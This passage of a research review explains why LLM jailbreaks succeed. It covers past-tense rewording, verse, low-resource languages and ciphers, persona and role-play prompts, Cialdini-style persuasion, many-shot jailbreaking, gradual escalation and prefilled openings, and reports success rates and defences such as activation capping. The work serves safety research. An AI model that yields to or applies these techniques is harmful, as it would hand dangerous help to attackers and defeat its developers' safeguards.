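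Sorokoletova and colleagues tested whether the model recognised verse at all. They summarised its attention, meaning how strongly each generated token drew on earlier ones, in 72 numbers per prompt. A probe on these numbers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy, while probes predicting whether an answer would be unsafe reached only about 66%. The first result is not very impressive, because verse and prose are punctuated differently. The second is weak evidence about safety, because the model might represent harm in parts of the network that the summary leaves out. The whole analysis also used only one mid-sized model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the device-by-device edits covered only 30 pairs.

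### The past tense

Changing a request's tense alters it much less than turning it into verse. With one of the maths-refusing models, a user would ask how shopkeepers used to work out 12 × 15 instead of asking for the answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests in the past tense and allowed 20 attempts at each. Success on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88% when GPT-4 judged the responses, or to 65% under a stricter judge. A single attempt was enough for 57% of the requests. Success rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B, the most resistant of the eight models in the main test.

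Those models are now old, but the comparison with the future tense is still one of the better clues to the cause. If refusal training covered only present-tense requests, a question about how people will do something should be about as unfamiliar as one about how they did it. But future-tense requests succeeded less often than past-tense ones on all eight models, with rates of 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unfamiliar grammar therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless refusal training happened to include more requests about the future than about the past.

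Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer that as one of two hypotheses. The other is that models treat questions about the past as more innocent. This is somewhat reasonable, because people who ask how something was done are often interested in history. Besides changing the tense, the rewriting could turn an order to write a guide into a question about what people used to do, which is arguably a different request. The attack may exploit a reasonable judgement that the model applies too broadly.

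The behaviour of OpenAI's o1 models, which reason in text before they answer, supports this reading. The past-tense attack succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview, though the answers tended to be less specific than an attacker would want. According to the summaries of its reasoning in successful cases, the model often recognised that the request might be harmful but answered because the question was historical.

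The researchers also tried to train the weakness away. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal, and mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the attack on the other 50 requests, and over-refusal on harmless requests about similar topics:

| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
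|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred examples stopped the attack even on requests that weren't in the training set, so the model could evidently learn to recognise harmful requests in the past tense. But, like any training against a particular attack, this doesn't show whether the new examples filled a gap in the training data or broke a link between the past tense and harmlessness. The rise in over-refusal shows that the model learned something too broad. Because the harmless test requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones, they don't show whether the model had started to refuse requests because they were in the past tense. Ordinary history questions would have tested that.

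OpenAI (2025) retested the past-tense attack a year later, when it and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. The attack often worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted most attacks but were most vulnerable to this one, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 largely resisted it. Reasoning before answering therefore isn't a complete defence, though something changed between o1 and o3.

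Rewording a harmful request in the past tense also works on image generators, according to *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026). Mukhopadhyay proposes that models associate harm with present-tense orders because safety datasets consist mostly of them, but tests only the attack, not this association. Nobody has shown the link by counting the tenses in a model's refusal data and then retraining the model on a balanced set.

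### Encodings and languages

Jailbreaks that use encoded text or rarely written languages are the most likely to exploit a simple gap in refusal training, which probably contains too little of such text, harmful or harmless, for the model to learn even a wrong association.

The early results fit this account. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), reports that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, those with little text online, jailbroke GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark study in which prompts in low-resource languages led to unsafe answers about three times as often as prompts in high-resource ones.

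An attacker can exploit a gap only if the model understands the request, which is less certain with these attacks than with a change of tense. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 sometimes resisted requests in languages such as Guarani, but OpenAI attributed this to poor comprehension. In other cases the model tries to answer but does so badly. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that attacks using ciphers and low-resource languages often avoided a refusal but scored lower for harmfulness than other attacks with similar refusal rates. Its authors expected the threat to grow as models became more fluent in these ciphers and languages.

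Results on encodings give that expectation some support. Base64, which GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't read, was one of the few attacks that still worked against o3 in OpenAI's tests. Encodings worked only occasionally against Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

For languages, the opposite seems to have happened in the leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) describes a rerun of MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful requests in several languages, on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rates of unsafe answers in low-resource and high-resource languages differed by no more than 1%. These companies' models got better at refusing harmful requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese while presumably also getting better at understanding those languages. This fits the gap account, which predicts that the weakness will disappear as training covers more languages, but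 the companies may also have trained against this attack specifically.

Smaller open models still refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, and researchers can use them to check whether a model really learned nothing about safety in those languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Yoruba and Khmer. They rarely refused harmless requests in any language.

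The researchers asked whether the models had failed to recognise the harm or had recognised it and answered anyway. Much as Zhang and colleagues did for single words, they computed a direction, here from the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages, $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$. Each new prompt $x$, with activation $h(x)$, then gets a harmfulness score:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

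Removing this direction from the activations cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in one model and to below 15% in the other two, so the models' refusals depended on that direction.

The same score also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in some languages where the model usually answered the harmful prompts. But the scores were lower overall. As a hypothetical example, a model might refuse when the score is above 5. In English, harmful prompts might average 8 and harmless ones 2, while in Yoruba they might average 4 and 1. The score would still separate them in Yoruba, but most harmful prompts would fall below the threshold.

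If that explanation is right, raising the scores should restore refusals without teaching the model anything new about harm. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction back in, refusals in low-resource languages rose, though they had to add more of it than in high-resource languages. They then trained a small classifier on the activations, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language, and used it to decide whether to add or remove the direction. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 points to 54.5. The model still answered some prompts after the researchers added the direction, so low scores aren't the only cause of the failures.

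These models carried over some of what they had learned about harm from other languages, though too weakly to refuse reliably, so "nothing learned here" is too strong. The failure looks more like partial transfer than "wrong association learned", since no one has traced it to training examples that paired Yoruba or Khmer with compliance. Partial transfer may also explain the failures with verse and tense, but nobody has measured the scores for those in the same way.

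Like harmfulness, the assistant persona transfers imperfectly across languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied how Qwen3-32B represents the assistant it plays by default. For each of 31 languages, they computed a direction called the Assistant Axis by taking the model's average activation as an assistant and subtracting its average activation in other roles. They compared each language's axis with the English one using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

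The similarity ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Measurement noise can't explain this range, because two separate runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Similarity rose with a language's share of web text. The model's default state was also closer to role-play in low-resource languages, which might make it easier for a persona prompt to move the model out of its usual character.

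The evidence that these differences affect jailbreaks is thin. Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests in nine languages with the AIM persona and shifted the model's activations away from the assistant end of the axis. The model gave harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often with each language's own axis than with the English axis. This confirms that the axes aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't measure how much of the safety gap between languages comes from the persona. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts, and no person checked the translations.

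Chinese is an exception. The Chinese axis had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one, and the model's default and role-playing states were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. A shortage of training text can't explain this, since Chinese is among the most common languages on the web and Qwen's developer is Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the assistant learned an extra element of rule-following in Chinese, since Qwen3 models decline some political questions in Chinese or answer them falsely. Testing this would require Qwen's training data, which the researchers didn't have.

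## Why do personas and persuasion work?

Persona and persuasion attacks both take advantage of what a model learns in pretraining about how people talk and how they treat each other.

### How the assistant becomes the default character

To predict the next line of a novel, a model has to track what each character knows and wants, and to predict the next forum post, it has to track which users are polite and which are hostile. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining therefore teaches a model to produce a huge range of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

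A developer can get a rough assistant from a model with no post-training by starting the prompt with a dozen or so conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers. The most likely continuation is then another helpful answer. Post-training makes this assistant character the default, so the developer no longer needs to include the examples.

Some of the assistant's odd habits fit this account. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Anthropic had no obvious reason to train a model to talk as if it had a body, but people with bodies wrote its training text. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains.

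If they are right, refusal training mostly teaches the model what the assistant would do, and much less about what a pirate or a crooked stockbroker would do. A persona prompt then works by making the most likely next words those of a character who wouldn't refuse. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation in which refusal training doesn't cover a type of speaker, just as it may not cover a language or a cipher.

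### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant persona inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Yoo and colleagues later applied the same method to different languages.

The researchers drew up 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five prompts for each. In every role, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A second model filtered out answers that weren't in character. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role $r$ to get $\bar{h}_r$, and did the same for the model's answers as itself to get $\bar{h}_A$. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the assistant and the average of the $R$ roles that the model fully adopted:

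$$v = \bar{h}_A - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

The further an activation lies in this direction, the more assistant-like the model's current character.

Subtracting one average from another always gives some direction, so the calculation alone doesn't show that the axis matters. Lu and colleagues therefore also computed the direction along which the roles differed most, without using the assistant's answers. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were at one end, and roles such as bard and ghost were at the other. The default assistant was near the consultant end, and the direction was similar to the Assistant Axis in all three models.

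The axis seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers pushed two pretrained models along it and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the models described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a religious purpose less often.

The main test used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it. Depending on the model, the questions got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time on their own and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the personas. Pushing the activations towards the assistant lowered the rate considerably, though the models usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. For example, Llama playing an eco-extremist recommended boycotts instead of vandalism.

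Lu and colleagues also put the models in each of the 275 roles, asked an unrelated question, and then asked a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Answers at the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Distance wasn't the only factor, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the models gave more harmful answers as the demon.

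### The pull back towards the assistant

Ordinary requests for help can undo a persona. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a broker of inside information. Its activations moved away from the assistant's normal range, and it gave unethical advice. Questions about the broker's past moved the activations further away, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved them back. After several such requests, they returned to the normal range. Qwen then refused a question about getting a fake passport in half of the attempts, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

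The same pattern appeared in thousands of simulated messages without jailbreaks. Requests for practical instructions, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the assistant persona. Emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away from it. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the model was to the assistant persona, so a character may last only as long as the user keeps sending messages that suit it.

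Other studies find that models can drift either towards or away from their default persona. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that models told to be sarcastic or cold drifted back towards their default manner over 100 turns. But *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially away from the assistant persona, mainly in identity and tone. In the study by Lu and colleagues, coding kept models close to the assistant persona, but those conversations lasted at most 15 turns.

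### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to build a defence called activation capping. It sets a minimum position on the axis, $\tau$, and corrects any activation $h$ that falls below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis scaled to length one, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along it. Suppose $\tau$ is 5. An activation at 7 stays where it is, because the minimum is 0. An activation at 2 gives a minimum of −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and brings it up to 5. Unlike a constant push towards the assistant, capping does nothing while the model is in its normal range.

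The researchers had to cap several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. With the best settings, harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose those settings using the same kinds of test, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new tests. After a 60% reduction, a model that had given harmful answers to 80% of the prompts would still give them to about 32%.

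Capping may leave so many attacks successful because being in character and not refusing are partly separate problems. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes an experiment on role-play attacks that used one internal direction for the persona and another for refusal. Suppressing the persona alone left the attack success rate almost unchanged at 79.5%. Strengthening refusal alone lowered it to 38.0%, and doing both lowered it to 17.5%.

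### Which part of the role-play matters?

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* splits four role-play prompts into a character, a scenario and a closing set of rules and instructions, then tests every combination on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts use professional settings, such as military intelligence or historical analysis.

Adding the scenario to the instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the character to both raised it by only 12.4 points. The character therefore mattered least in these prompts, though a demon might have had a larger effect than the intelligence analyst did. The large effect of the instructions suggests that many "persona" attacks work partly because of the instructions that come with the role.

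The models still detected the harm in role-play requests. In three of them, the difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength while the model read the request, but only 9% to 14% just before the answer began. When the model refused despite the role-play, 26% to 30% remained at that point. Changing the activations there could restore refusals, but not only for harmful requests. In Gemma, an edit that reversed the role-play's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests by 87.4 percentage points.

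### Persuasion experiments

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven principles of human persuasion work on GPT-4o mini. The principles come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. Each persuasive prompt had a control version of similar length and tone. The model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. According to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for drugs.

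The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), used 126,000 conversations with three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All the requests were for help making one of six regulated substances. Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Insults, GPT-4o mini (2025) | Drugs, three models (2026) |
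|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert asks, or vouches for the user | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | The model first grants a milder request | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to some trouble for the model | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | Other people or models commonly do this | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
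| Unity | The person asking is like family | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

Every persuasion principle raised compliance in each of the three newer models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The size of the increases varied a lot. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Haiku 4.5's compliance with a question about a steroid rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking changed from a stranger to a sister.

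The table isn't enough to rank the principles, because the effects depend on how the prompts are worded. In the control prompt for the 2025 authority test, for example, someone with no knowledge of AI vouched for the user. Mentioning that person could have made the model less willing to comply, which would account for some of the 40-point difference. The commitment prompt includes an earlier answer from the model, so it is also a short version of gradual escalation.

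The 2026 rates are high partly because the researchers chose substances that the models helped with only some of the time. They also counted partial answers as successes, even though these left out details such as quantities. On more clearly harmful requests, persuasion is much less effective against the strongest models, as Franco found in tests of recent Claude models.

Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text that people defer to experts, return favours and go easier on their families. Human raters may then reinforce these habits by preferring polite, cooperative answers. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*) that a model became more likely to do something if told that a survey of people had recommended it, while a survey of AIs had no effect, which fits an explanation based on human text. They added that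 newer models complied far less when they detected the tactic, so the researchers had to hide time pressure in a list of dull technical details.

If models simply copied human habits, though, other well-known techniques should work on them too. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested one in which the user makes an extreme request, gets a refusal and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 experiment on people, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%, although later studies found smaller effects. Jordan used 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about an institution, first in an extreme form and then in a mild one. These were the results for five of the nine models:

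| Model | Mild question alone | After refusing the extreme version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |

The last three are the models from the 2026 persuasion study. All seven of Cialdini's principles worked on them, but this technique made Haiku less compliant and had no clear effect on the other two. Models from different companies learn from similar human text, so the differences probably come largely from post-training. But Jordan's questions are all of one kind, and the technique didn't significantly help with any model on requests from public benchmarks.

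### Accident or intended ability?

These results could mean that models have learned an accidental link between playing a character and having permission to answer. They could also mean that two abilities developers wanted, playing characters and responding to social context, conflict with refusal, which would be a case of competing objectives.

The maths-refusing models could provide a harmless test of why personas work. A researcher would ask a model for 12 × 15 twice, once while it plays a maths teacher and once while it plays a gardener who hates sums. The model should answer in both roles if it treats any role-play as permission, but only as the teacher if it is working out what the character would do.

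The comparison between the angel and the demon comes closest to this test, and it favours the second reading. Comparing the angel with no role at all would be more informative. If the model also gave more harmful answers as the angel than with no role, some of the effect would come from role-play itself.

Training experiments also suggest a conflict. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) describes versions of Llama 3 8B trained on role-play data in which villains' dialogue made up anywhere from none to half of the total. As that share rose, the models got better at role-play and their safety scores fell. Conversely, *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training makes models worse at portraying villains. A result in *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) is harder to explain this way, because Stephen Hawking isn't a villain, yet training models to play him also weakened their refusals. But the role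 may not be the cause, because further training on harmless data can weaken refusals without any character, as it did with the maths-refusing models.

Activation capping is some evidence that a model can sometimes play a villain without treating the role as permission to help with harm. With capping on, Qwen still played the broker of inside information, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. None of the four ability tests measured how well the capped models acted, though, and a polite, law-abiding broker may be a poor performance. Having people rate villains played with and without capping would help to settle whether capping makes the acting worse.

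For persuasion, the answer probably depends on the cue. A developer may well want a model to give a nurse more detail about drug doses than it gives a child. It's much harder to see why someone's sister should get help making a steroid when a stranger doesn't. Kinship doesn't indicate that the request is harmless, so its effect on Haiku looks like an unintended association. The matched prompts provide the controlled change of cue that the second of the four tests requires. But nobody has traced the effect to training data or removed it by retraining, and it may be a side effect of a broader, useful ability to understand relationships.

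Researchers could distinguish the two readings by retraining the model and checking whether it loses useful abilities. They would add training examples of characters who refuse harmful requests without stepping out of character, such as a pirate who boasts about robbing ships but won't explain how to make a poison. Other examples would give sisters and strangers the same answer. A drop in successful attacks wouldn't be enough to decide the question, so the researchers would also have to check whether the model still plays convincing villains and still gives the nurse her extra detail. If it does both, the permission was an accident that training can remove. If it gets worse at them as it gets safer, the attacks depend on abilities that developers want to keep.

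## Why do examples and imitated text work?

A persuasive prompt gives the model a reason to answer, but a prompt can also make an answer the most likely next text without giving a reason. It might contain the first words of a reply, a passage that sounds like the model's own reasoning, or invented exchanges in which an assistant has already answered similar questions.

### Learning from examples

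A model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, as with the labelled film reviews, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) reports that with enough examples it works about as well as supervised training and can override tendencies from pretraining.

It can override refusal too. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues put invented exchanges, sometimes hundreds of them, before a harmful request. In each exchange, an assistant answered a question it should have refused. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256. About 128 were enough to make all five models in one comparison, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give malevolent answers to a personality test. Prompts that long had only recently become possible. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot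 jailbreaking* (2024), models could take in about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and a year later some could take in a million.

Success rates show nothing until an attack starts to succeed, so Anil and colleagues also measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular unwanted answer. A lower loss means a more likely answer. On every task they tried, the average loss fell as a power of the number of examples, $n$:

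$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{unwanted answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$C$ sets how high the loss starts, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is its floor. With the invented values $C = 4$, $\alpha = 1/2$ and $K = 0$, the loss is $4/\sqrt{n}$, which is 2 with 4 examples and 0.5 with 64. The probability of the answer is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, so it rises from about 14% to 61%. This calculation suits questions with one-word answers. A long reply has so many possible wordings that each one is very improbable, even if the model is certain to comply in some form.

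The loss on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, followed the same kind of curve. This suggests the attack uses ordinary in-context learning, though different mechanisms can produce similar curves. Two other results support this explanation. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples and were also easier to jailbreak with them. The examples also had to be varied to work on a topic they didn't cover. When all of them were about discrimination, the model still refused requests about deception, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception itself. The model seems to have learned from the varied set that this assistant answers everything.

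### Can training stop it?

Anil and colleagues tried ordinary post-training, and then training on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, each with a harmless final reply. Both raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ almost unchanged. In the invented case, doubling $C$ to 8 means that an attacker needs 256 examples instead of 64 to bring the loss down to 0.5, which is still possible with a long enough prompt. Halving $\alpha$ to 1/4 instead would be a much better defense, because the attacker would need 4,096.

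Changing the prompt was a better defense than changing the model. On one set of requests, an attack with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals at the start of the prompt lowered the success rate only to 54%, but putting warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%.

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the curve by training. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. The two researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply, everyday chats, and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples. Half of the attacks used made-up labels in place of the special markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. A company can strip the real markers from a user's input, which would force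 an attacker to invent labels like these.

When shown 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, the original model gave an acceptable reply 4% of the time and the retrained model gave one every time, according to one judge. On one set of harmful questions, the share of acceptable replies rose from 56% to 98%. The retrained model learned a new puzzle from examples as well as the original did, and it refused fewer harmless requests. Its main weakness was in long, ordinary conversations, where the judges usually preferred the original model's replies.

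Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded because of the made-up labels, since the training didn't generalise to new attacks without them. Their model was limited to 8,192 tokens, so they couldn't check whether the curve stays flat over hundreds of examples. The model's small size may also have helped. Even before the training, the made-up labels stopped the attack on all three sets of harmful questions, perhaps because the model couldn't parse them. But Anil and colleagues had found that changing the labels made the attack slightly more effective on a stronger model.

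### Examples as temporary training

If many examples work about as well as training, reading them might change the model's internals in a similar way. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at how two small open models represented one harmful request as the number of examples before it increased. With one example, the request's activations were among those of harmful prompts. They moved towards those of harmless prompts with each increase, and with 16 examples they were entirely on the harmless side.

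Chen and colleagues describe this as a fine-tuning step that lasts only as long as the prompt. In their approximation, $N$ examples shift the activation $Z$ for a request $x$ by

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The last term gives the change in weights that would make the answer in example $i$ more likely, and the term before it converts that change in weights into a change in activations. The weights themselves stay as they are.

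If harmful examples act like harmful training, an example of a refusal should act like safety training. Chen and colleagues added one fixed example of a refused request after the user's request. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of a 32-example attack fell from 63.5% to 4.2%. Refusals of harmless prompts barely rose, from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest.

The defence works, but the results don't fit the theory well. The formula averages over the examples, so unless $\eta$ grows with $N$, it doesn't explain why 16 examples move the activation further than one. It also ignores their order, but the same refusal left the success rate at 58.0% when it came at the start of the prompt and at 42.5% in the middle. These models read from left to right, so an example placed after the request can't change how the model has already represented the request, only what comes later. A simpler explanation is that the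 model tends to continue the most recent pattern, which is now a refusal.

The examples may not even need to be harmful. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges, harmless ones, a single repeated exchange, ordinary prose, or meaningless filler, and then asked one of 50 harmful questions. On Llama models, harmless exchanges worked at least as well as harmful ones, and filler often did too. The length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples. Kim and colleagues conclude that long prompts weaken refusal regardless of their content.

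But most of their prompts also opened with an instruction that gave the model a secret role, which is itself a jailbreak technique. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly refused until the prompt was close to its maximum length. Length alone also can't easily explain why examples about discrimination failed on Claude 2.0 while more varied ones succeeded. Long prompts may well weaken refusal on some models, with in-context learning as a separate effect.

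### When the earlier answers are real

In gradual escalation, the attacker builds up real exchanges with the model instead of inventing them, starting with a question it will answer and asking for a little more each time. If a model refuses to do maths, a user might ask who first used multiplication tables, then how schools taught them, then what a page of one looked like, and finally what 12 × 15 is. Each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next, so by the last question the conversation shows an assistant that has been talking about arithmetic for some time. Because the model really wrote those answers, there are no forged markers to strip out.

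The commitment experiments by Meincke and colleagues are a two-step version of this, in which GPT-4o mini insulted the user far more readily after it had agreed to a milder insult. Chen and colleagues tested a longer version, an automated attack called Crescendo, and compared it with invented examples on requests from HarmBench:

| Model | Invented examples | With an added refusal | Gradual escalation | With an added refusal |
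|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0% |

The paper is inconsistent about Qwen's 39.5% rate, which it attributes to 32 examples in one place and implies took 256 in another. All four models are also old by now. Still, escalation worked about five times as often as invented examples on GPT-4o and Gemini, so resistance to one attack evidently doesn't bring resistance to the other.

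It's less clear that the model's own answers are the reason. An escalating attack can adapt to each reply, unlike a fixed set of examples. Its last message can also refer back to earlier ones instead of naming what the user wants, so it may contain fewer alarming words. To separate these effects, a researcher could keep all the user's messages and replace the model's earlier answers with refusals or with bland replies of the same length. If the final request then failed, the attack depended on the earlier answers. The added refusal in the table partly tests this, because it changes the latest example of how the assistant behaves. It stopped every escalation attack, but it would probably also stop attacks that work in other ways.

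### Why the first words matter

The words a model has already written in its current reply are also context. Wei and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a model was more likely to answer if its reply opened agreeably. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025, first released in 2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues traced this to how refusal training changes a model.

They started with pretrained models, which had no refusal training, and made each reply begin with a few words of a refusal. The model wrote the rest. These are the shares of harmful requests that got harmful answers:

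| Opening words | Llama 2 7B, pretrained | Gemma 7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When its response began with "I apologize, but I cannot", a model without refusal training looked about as safe as one with it. The models had learned from ordinary text that people who write this rarely go on to do what they were asked. Refusal training could therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings more likely, without changing what it would write after any other opening.

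To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the finished chat models with their pretrained versions. They gave both models a harmful request $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer, $y_{<k}$, and measured how much the two disagreed about the next token:

$$D_k = \sum_{w} \pi_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

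The sum is over every possible next token $w$, and $\pi$ is the probability each model gives it. If both models give the same probabilities, $D_k$ is 0. With only two possible tokens, if the chat model gave them 90% and 10% and the pretrained model gave them 10% and 90%, $D_k$ would be about 1.76.

In both Llama and Gemma, the chat and pretrained models disagreed strongly on the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would have. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also report in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that safety training changes the early tokens most and leaves later ones close to the pretrained model.

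The usual training methods encourage models to refuse only at the start of a reply, although developers didn't intend this. In supervised examples, the refusal comes first because nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then declines to finish. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so training has almost no chance to penalise it for finishing one.

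To remedy this, Qi and colleagues trained a model on the missing examples, which were replies that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. This training changed the model's predictions later in harmful answers and made it more resistant to openings imposed by an attacker, optimised attack strings, and repeated sampling at unusual settings.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to deepen safety training held out only against short imposed openings. It tested openings of up to 2,500 tokens. In tests run without access to the models' internals, refusal rates fell to between 0% and 15% as the opening grew, but returned to at least 90% when the marker that normally begins an assistant's turn was inserted after the harmful text. The models could still recognize that they should refuse, and seem to have learned to make that decision only at the start of a turn.

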